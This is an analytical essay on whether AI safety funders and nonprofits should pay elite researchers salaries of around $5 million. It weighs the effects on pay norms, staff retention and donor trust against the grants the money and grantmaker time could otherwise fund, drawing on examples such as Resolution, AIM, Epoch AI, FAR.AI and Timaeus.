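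Whether the extra $5 million is wasted depends on how many new people it attracts. Higher pay could bring more engineers into AI safety over several years. In the short run, the supply of experienced safety researchers is limited, and if organisations bid for the same ones, funders pay more for the same work.

Generous pay for ordinary staff probably puts more pressure on other nonprofits than one elite salary would. At Resolution, a level 4 researcher earns $346,000. A small nonprofit that spends $2 million a year on ten researchers could afford fewer than six at that rate. In its launch post, Resolution conceded that large organisations can raise money more easily, and promised to advocate for smaller ones with funders.

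Funders can make this inequality worse when they encourage their strongest grantees to pay more, as Coefficient Giving does. Groups that can't get bigger budgets still have to compete with those grantees for staff.

There is little direct evidence so far that other safety nonprofits have raised pay because of Resolution. METR had raised pay 12% by June 2026, before Resolution's known adverts in September, and was already trying to match base salaries at labs. Apollo Research promised in September to raise salaries soon, which fits the timing better, but it gave no reason and also competes with labs.

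Some people who joined Resolution also had reasons unrelated to pay. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving gives family reasons for leaving the UK's AI Security Institute and returning to the Bay Area. Timaeus merged with Resolution instead of trying to outbid it for Timaeus's own staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, which reports that the combined organisation was approaching 30 people. The founders' stated reason was that their lines of research fit together. If smaller groups keep joining larger ones, the field could have fewer independent employers even if none of them raises pay.

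Nonprofits also use each other's salaries as a guide. When MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reconsidered its pay, Ryan Kidd collected the salaries that many other safety organisations had reported in their tax filings for 2019 to 2023. A board that did the same after a $5 million hire would find that salary in the data, although filings appear long after a hire and job adverts make pay public much sooner.

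Low pay can spread in the same way. AIM believes that the charities it helps to start have copied its frugality. Their founders set their own salaries, which fell within a narrow range despite very different personal circumstances. AIM has also heard informal reports of financial strain, sometimes serious, among founders who followed its example. None of these charities had to match AIM's pay to keep their staff, so an influential organisation can evidently shift pay elsewhere just by setting a norm.

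### Staff who leave policy or operations work

A single elite salary is unlikely to draw many people out of operations, because an operations manager can't switch to a $5 million research job. The gap between ordinary research and operations salaries matters more. At Resolution, level 3 researchers earn only $38,000 more than operations staff, and few people would retrain for that. But a policy analyst with a computer science degree might not need to retrain, and a student who could do either kind of work might choose research partly for the money.

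Losing even a few senior operations staff could harm AI safety nonprofits. These staff are already hard to find, and most of the field's training programmes prepare people for research. A nonprofit without a good head of operations may be unable to hire the researchers it has money for.

Raising only the researchers' pay would cost the nonprofit in the example $1.2 million, but would widen the pay gap between them and other staff. Raising everyone's pay by the same percentage would cost $3 million. The extra $1.8 million would keep operations and policy work from becoming less attractive relative to research.

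A reader of AIM's pay announcement raised a similar worry, that paying AIM's own staff up to £90,000 might lead people to take jobs there instead of founding charities, which often can't afford such salaries. AIM replied that many of the people drawn to its founder programme want to be founders rather than staff, and that only four of its 20 or so employees had been through the programme. AIM was defending its own policy, but it is reasonable to think that people who strongly prefer one kind of work won't leave it for a modest raise.

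Funders may be drawing people away from nonprofits too. *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* (Sharp, 2026) reports that funders with new AI wealth, and the social impact teams at AI labs, want to hire people with technical and programme experience from nonprofits and are willing to pay far more than those nonprofits could. Sharp writes about philanthropy in general, not AI safety, but a funder worried about how a grantee's $5 million salary would affect the sector should also consider the effect of its own recruiting.

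### Donors and the public

A US charity can't keep a very high salary secret, because it has to disclose what it pays certain highly paid employees. Companies have more ways to keep pay secret. About a third of US companies had contracts that forbade staff from discussing their pay, according to Card and colleagues, though several states outlawed such contracts.

Donors may dislike a very high salary even if the researcher deserves it. Modest pay is some evidence that people believe in their work, since someone who could earn twice as much elsewhere has little reason to exaggerate a project's value to keep the job. An elite researcher who left a $30 million job for a $5 million one would have made a huge sacrifice, but a newspaper reader would see only the $5 million salary.

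How much this costs depends on who funds the charity. Resolution has one funder, which approved a budget for high pay in advance, so it would lose little if small donors disapproved. A charity that received $4 million a year from the public and lost a quarter of it should add that $1 million to the cost of the hire. OpenAI's donors apparently tolerated a salary of $1.9 million in 2016, but they were a few wealthy people from the technology industry and may not be typical.

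Public trust matters most for organisations that check labs' claims. When such a group criticises a company, the company could point to the group's high salaries and call it just another business. That would be a poor argument against the group's findings, but legislators and journalists might still be less willing to rely on the group.

Sanders and Schneier go further and argue that scientific institutions should use fairness to attract people. They want universities to raise pay for graduate students and postdocs and limit its growth for well-known professors. One of their reasons is that science depends on teams. They cite a study of publications from 1900 to 2011, in which papers by larger groups consistently had more impact. The study is a good argument against expecting one person to solve alignment, but it doesn't show that teams work better when their members earn similar amounts.

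They also report that highly cited AI researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups differ in age as well as ability, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of talent. Still, an institution that limits pay at the top should expect to lose some of its best young researchers.

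### Pay gaps that people accept

Many respected nonprofits have wide pay gaps. Hospitals often pay surgeons several times what they pay nurses, and American universities commonly pay professors of medicine or business far more than historians. Sanders and Schneier, who regret the trend, note that wage inequality in academia has been growing for decades. Universities still attract excellent staff, so large pay differences don't have to ruin an organisation. They may still do some harm, since the unhappy employees in the Californian experiment worked at a university.

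A safety nonprofit that paid one person 20 times the average would also have a much wider pay gap than most of these institutions. Resolution's highest advertised salary for in-person staff is only about four times its lowest for engineers and scientists.

Published pay levels can make differences easier to accept, because staff know what they would have to do to earn more, and managers can't just reward whoever bargains hardest. Anthropic kept to its levels when Meta tried to hire its staff. But publishing salaries without giving reasons could make things worse, since information about pay upset lower-paid staff in California. The Indian experiment suggests that colleagues also need to see why someone is at a higher level. A $5 million salary would be more than five times Resolution's top level, so a charity would have to create a new level, with requirements so demanding that most of its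 researchers would agree hardly anyone meets them.

*On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* suggests another option, a bonus that employees direct to a charity of their choice. A researcher could receive $1 million in salary and choose where another $4 million goes. Colleagues and the public would probably resent this less than a $5 million salary. But it would appeal only to someone who cares a lot about giving, and the funder would be letting a researcher decide where $4 million of its grant money goes each year.

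### The cost of low pay

Keeping salaries low also distorts who works at nonprofits. In April 2026, AIM surveyed its staff, who then earned about £42,000 to £55,000. Of those who responded, 47% relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work, and 88% were saving less for the long term than they would like. 35% said they were at least somewhat likely to look for another job within a year if their pay didn't change.

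In the same survey, 94% of respondents backed pay based on need, more than backed any alternative. But the sample was small. All four percentages would fit a survey of 17 people, with each person counting for about six percentage points. Staff who hoped for a raise also had a reason to stress their money problems. AIM's hiring record is more convincing because it doesn't depend on survey answers. At least three times in 18 months, AIM lost its preferred candidate over a pay gap of about £5,000 a year.

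AIM concluded that low pay had selected for people who could afford to accept it, such as those with savings, family money or a partner who earned more. It now lets London staff ask for the salary they need, between £40,000 and £90,000, without negotiation. Average pay rose by only about £10,000, and most requests were well below the top of the range, although outsiders had warned that everyone would ask for the maximum. AIM acknowledges that this may not last, because people with higher needs had been less likely to join or stay under the old policy.

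*On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* adds that nonprofit pay policies often ignore performance, so the most talented people give up the most by working at a nonprofit. It recommends that leaders raise salaries to make up for missing equity and ask grantmakers for the money.

Safety nonprofits pay much more than AIM, and few people need family money to live on $250,000 a year. The problem is worse near the bottom of the field's pay range. FAR.AI advertised a $100,000 salary for research engineers in Berkeley, where a parent with student debt might have to refuse a job that a colleague with savings could take.

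This is a good reason to raise ordinary salaries, but a weak one for paying a single person $5 million. A charity that lost a candidate over $30,000 a year could solve the problem for $30,000 a year, or $330,000 if it gave ten colleagues the same raise. The $5 million in the example would cover a 50% raise for all 40 existing staff.

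## What other grants would the money have paid for?

Five researchers at $5 million a year each would cost $25 million a year before tax. Coefficient Giving spends slightly less than that on a year of support for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. Hiring the five would displace a grant that valuable only if funders are short of money. If they are short of grantmakers or good applicants instead, the money might not have gone to another grant anyway.

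### What similar sums have bought

The last column of the table shows how far one year of the five salaries would go.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | What $25 million would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, 2026 | More than $70 million over two years | Expanding its technical safety research | Less than nine months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | $68 million over three years | Roughly tripling its capacity | About 13 months |
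| FAR.AI, 2025 | More than $30 million from several funders | Doubling its research staff and starting new programmes | At most 83% of the total |
| Alignment Project, launched 2025 | £27 million from a coalition | 60 projects in its first round | About 70% of the total |
| Timaeus, 2023 | $143,200 | A six-month research project | About 175 such grants |

Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That is a third of the $68 million, so it is probably the first of three yearly payments. The main grants in April 2024 and April 2025 were $4.1 million and $8.5 million. The increase since 2025, about $14 million a year, would almost be enough to pay three researchers $5 million each.

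FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It also planned a technical governance team, fellowships for at least 20 people a year and a third annual workshop. FAR.AI can do a lot with the money partly because it pays most of its research engineers less than $200,000.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project spreads its money much more widely. Its first 60 grants support economists at Yale and MIT who study rules and incentives for AI systems, and physicists at Stanford who want to make the results of training easier to predict. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 reached the shortlist.

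That left 41 shortlisted projects without a grant. The 60 winners received at most £450,000 each on average, since some of the £27 million may be for later rounds. At that average, the other 41 would have cost up to £18.5 million, or about $25 million at $1.33 to the pound. The money for a year of five elite salaries could therefore have funded all 41. But expert reviewers had turned those projects down, and some presumably weren't worth funding at any price.

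Timaeus shows how little money a good project can need at the start. Its founders had no other funding when they asked for money on Manifund, a platform for charitable projects, to spend six months testing developmental interpretability. The field studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* reports that four regrantors, people whom Manifund gives a budget to donate as they see fit, contributed $143,200. Larger funders followed, including Open Philanthropy, which gave $1,557,000 according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025). Timaeus became part of Resolution in 2026.

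*Regranting in 2026* (2026), Manifund's review of the programme, treats the first grant like shares in a startup and calculates that it would now be worth $7.6 million, or 53 times the original sum. This measures how much other funders later paid, not what the research achieved. The example was also chosen in hindsight, and a funder who spent $25 million on 175 projects in 2023 could not have expected them all to do as well as Timaeus. A fairer comparison uses Manifund's whole regranting budget to date, which also paid for the projects that went nowhere. That budget is $5.2 million, about the cost of one elite researcher for one year.

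These grants bought such different things that no single measure, such as papers or researchers per dollar, can rank them. Epoch AI publishes data that governments and researchers use, FAR.AI trains newcomers, and Timaeus developed a theory that may or may not help to align powerful models. Someone who expects alignment to be very hard will value the theory more than the data, while someone who expects governments to make the crucial decisions may value the data more.

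Listing well-known grants also exaggerates what a salary would displace. If Coefficient Giving needed $25 million, it would turn down the weakest proposals it had been planning to accept rather than cancel its support for Epoch AI. Few people outside the organisation would have heard of those proposals.

### Are funders short of money or of people?

In 2026 Coefficient Giving named staff time as the main limit on its impact. Julian Hazell, who was a grantmaker there for two and a half years, makes the same case in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). He estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time, though he spent just 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million.

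Hazell regularly saw Coefficient Giving reject or delay proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them. He can imagine money becoming the bottleneck one day, but thinks the field is far from that point.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that this money usually stays unspent for another year when the organisation hires one fewer person.

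A grantmaker who places $30 million a year places $125,000 per working day, assuming 240 working days. Suppose they need 20 days to investigate a grantee's plan to hire five researchers for $25 million. They could have placed $2.5 million in other grants in that time. If staff time is the only thing in short supply, the five hires displace $2.5 million of grantmaking this year, not $25 million. Small grants take much more staff time per dollar. At two days each, 175 grants the size of Timaeus's would take one person almost a year and a half. A shortage of grantmakers therefore favours large, simple grants, which can include grants for a few very high salaries.

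But money left unspent this year is still available the next. If Coefficient Giving spends $25 million on salaries now, it has $25 million less for grants in later years, when it may have more staff to find good ones. How much those grants are worth depends on how much is lost by waiting. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. On that view, the five hires would displace later grants that have some value, but less than $25 million in grants made today.

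Some readers of the post doubted that grantmakers were so scarce. The blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could put an extra $10 million to good use, and asked why a funder with idle money hadn't already given it to them. Luke Muehlhauser, the post's author, answered that some groups want to rely less on Coefficient Giving and others are waiting for a grantmaker to look at them. Some, he added, could do good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.

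If a funder rejects proposals that it expects to do good, it has some better use for the money, even if staff time is scarcer. It has to hold a $5 million salary to the same standard as those proposals, rather than approve it just because the money is available.

Marcus Abramovitch, one of the four regrantors who backed Timaeus, estimated that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and about 50 on grantmaking. That is 28 people for each grantmaker, a load that did not seem unmanageable to him. He suggested that if there is plenty of money and too little to spend it on, some grantmakers should do research or run projects themselves. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the 1,400 excludes everyone who could be working on safety if funded, and that creating an organisation takes far more time than renewing a grant.

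Both sides could be partly right, because a shortage of grantmakers is hard to tell apart from a shortage of founders. Muehlhauser acknowledges in a footnote that good founders are scarce too, but adds that grantmakers can find more of them by spending longer on the search. In an earlier comment, Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited the funder's technical work, but also that its staff had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. Funding five expensive researchers in that period might have displaced very little other grantmaking.

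Funders can also handle more grants with the same staff by investigating each one less. Hazell wrote in June 2026 that AI safety grantmakers already seemed to accept less rigorous investigations than a year before. This is probably sensible for a $200,000 project, but it would be riskier for a salary of several million dollars, where the case for the grant depends entirely on one person's ability.

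### What Project Tailwind offers

Project Tailwind, the call for founders that Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026, is an attempt to turn money and staff time into new organisations. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* describes talent scouts, a bounty for referring successful founders, and pitch days with partner organisations. It has three sizes of grant, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*:

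| Stage | Amount | Usual period | One $5 million salary over that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing an idea | $200,000 to $2 million | 9–18 months | $3.75–7.5 million |
| Building an organisation | $2 million to $20 million | 18–36 months | $7.5–15 million |
| Growing a proven team | $20 million to more than $200 million | Not stated | $20 million over four years |

Coefficient Giving tells founders that they can pay themselves and their teams competitive salaries, and it asks people whose main hesitation is pay to get in touch because this is "usually a solvable problem." The size of its grants suggests that it means salaries closer to $500,000 than to $5 million. Over two years, a founder on $500,000 a year would take $1 million of a $10 million budget, while a founder on $5 million a year would take all of it. Only the largest grants leave room for the higher salary, and Coefficient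 Giving reserves them for outstanding founding teams and organisations with a strong record.

With $25 million, the funder could instead give twelve teams the maximum of $2 million each to develop an idea. Most might fail, but each would find out within 18 months whether its idea worked, and the funder could put more money into the ones that did. The funder would learn less from paying five salaries, since all five are bets on people who are already famous. But twelve teams need twelve good founders, and Coefficient Giving's use of scouts and bounties suggests they are hard to find.

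Funders can also bet on an exceptional person by funding an institute that person leads. Coefficient Giving recently approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal (one of the highest honours in mathematics), who is founding an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. The approval came 12 days after their first conversation. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and 30 to 100 by September 2027. If the $10 million has to cover those hires, most of it can't be for Tsimerman's own pay. The funder is counting on his reputation to attract other people, which is cheaper than bidding for each of them. This may not work as well with engineers, whose outside offers are much higher than most mathematicians'.

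### Why small funds face a different choice

Money is scarce for a small fund. The $5.2 million that Manifund's regrantors have had since 2023 would cover about one year's pay for one researcher earning $5 million a year. The fund would have to give up every early project it might have found in that time. Small funders are good at backing early projects because they can quickly approve work that is too small or too odd for a large institution to investigate.

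Money from funders other than Coefficient Giving is also harder to replace. Muehlhauser notes that grantees want several funders and that such money is scarcer. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Epoch AI $451,000, about 2% of what Coefficient Giving paid it that month. That grant makes Epoch AI slightly less dependent on one donor. If the fund spent the money on topping up an elite researcher's salary instead, Coefficient Giving couldn't restore that independence by giving Epoch AI more.

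So a small fund that wanted to help with a very expensive hire would do better to pay for a related cost, such as a trial project before the offer. It could leave the salary to a funder with a large budget and few grantmakers.

### Where large new sums could go

If AI wealth brings in billions of dollars for safety, funders will need to decide where to spend it. The main proposals have quite different implications for very high pay.

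Scaling up existing groups takes grantmakers the least time, because they already know the people and have seen their work. It also suits an expensive hire, who could join a working team instead of building one. But a successful group can usually spend extra money on several good researchers at ordinary salaries, and it would have to explain to its other researchers why one newcomer earns ten times as much. Funders who favour this approach will tend to raise pay for whole teams before paying millions to one person.

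Founding new organisations makes sense if no one is doing the important work. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* lists ideas that its grantmakers want to fund, and invites existing teams to take them on too. In this case, extra pay should go first to a founder, because an organisation can't employ anyone else until someone starts it. But a huge salary leaves a new group less time to prove itself before its money runs out.

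A funder that buys computing power doesn't have to bid against other employers for people. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and gave Epoch AI $600,000 for this in July 2026. Earlier, Open Philanthropy paid $1,443,540 over three years for a cluster for several academic safety researchers to share (Longterm Wiki, *Hofvarpnir Studios*). One researcher's $5 million salary would have paid for that cluster for about ten years. A grantee can also stop renting computing power when a project ends. But computing power is useful only to people with good ideas for using it, so the case for very high pay is strongest for someone who can direct a lot of it well.

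Some people would put most new money into policy. They argue that companies can ignore safety research unless the law requires them to act on it, and that campaigns and advertising could spend large sums quickly because those industries already exist. Their plan would include little very high pay for researchers. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance projects, *Request for Proposals*, described typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year, so one $5 million salary would cover between two and 25 of them for a year. But Hazell reports that the funder later paused this call, partly to free staff to find and create projects themselves, so money alone wouldn't have produced more grants here either.

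The law also limits how a foundation can spend money on politics. US charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying and can't support candidates, and Astral Codex Ten points out that candidates and some partisan groups therefore need small donors. A salary at a research charity doesn't displace those donations, because the foundation couldn't legally have made them.

The remaining option is to wait. Researchers with valuable shares may accept less once they can sell them, and AI may make some research skills much cheaper, so a patient funder would refuse most high premiums today. Coefficient Giving takes the opposite view, partly because it thinks transformative AI may come soon and partly because it expects more money to arrive. If it is right about the money, funders will later compete for the same limited number of good projects, and each dollar will achieve less. A funder who holds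 both beliefs should be more willing to pay a premium now.

### A rule for paying the premium

A funder should pay a premium as long as the expected gain from the hire is larger than the gain from the best grant it displaces. The cost has to include staff time as well as money:

Pay if: gain from the hire > value of the grants the money would have funded + value of the grants the staff time would have produced

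A grantee could often hire several ordinary researchers instead of one elite researcher. Paying someone $5 million costs $5.84 million with the tax on charity pay, and adding $450,000 for an ordinary researcher's overheads brings the total to about $6.3 million. A researcher on Resolution's level 5 salary costs about $900,000, including the same overheads. The grantee could therefore hire seven level 5 researchers for the same money, and should prefer the elite researcher only if that person would achieve more than all seven.

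That assumes the funder can find seven suitable people. If only two apply, the other $4.5 million goes to the funder's next-best project, which may be much less useful, so hiring the elite researcher looks better by comparison. A shortage of good people therefore raises the pay a funder can justify, provided the hire brings someone new into the field.

The size of the budget also matters, because a hire that takes up more of it forces the funder to give up better grants. Suppose the weakest grants in a budget achieve one unit of good per million dollars and the best achieve three, with the rest spread evenly in between. These units are invented and don't measure any real grant. To pay for a hire, the funder cuts its weakest grants first. The table shows how much good five hires would have to do to be worth their pay, before tax and excluding staff time.

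| Pay per person | Break-even gain, 2024 ($168 million budget) | Break-even gain, 2026 ($1 billion budget) |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 29 units | 26 units |
| $30 million | 284 units | 173 units |
| $62.5 million | More than the whole budget | 410 units |

Growth in the budget between 2024 and 2026 made little difference to the case for paying someone $5 million, because in both years the funder would give up only grants near the bottom of its list. It did make the most expensive hires easier to justify. Five hires at $30 million each would have displaced all but the best $18 million of grants in 2024, so they would have had to achieve about 65% more than in 2026 to be worth it.

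The example assumes that the weakest grants are equally good in 2024 and 2026, which may be wrong. If Coefficient Giving has had to fund projects half as useful, five hires at $5 million would need to achieve only about 13 units in 2026. If new founders and faster hiring have given it better projects to choose from, its weakest grants could be better than in 2024, and the hires would need to achieve more. Coefficient Giving reports finding many opportunities it is excited about while still refusing good ones, which somewhat supports the second possibility.

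The 2024 budget wasn't a fixed limit, since the donors had much more money. Paying five researchers $5 million each might have displaced few or no grants that year. The greater loss would have been the time of a very small technical team. In 2026 the funder has more grantmakers, but each also has more projects waiting.

A funder should apply the rule to one hire at a time. The first researcher on a shortlist may be worth far more than the grant they displace. The fifth is probably a weaker candidate but costs just as much, and displaces a slightly better grant than the first researcher did.
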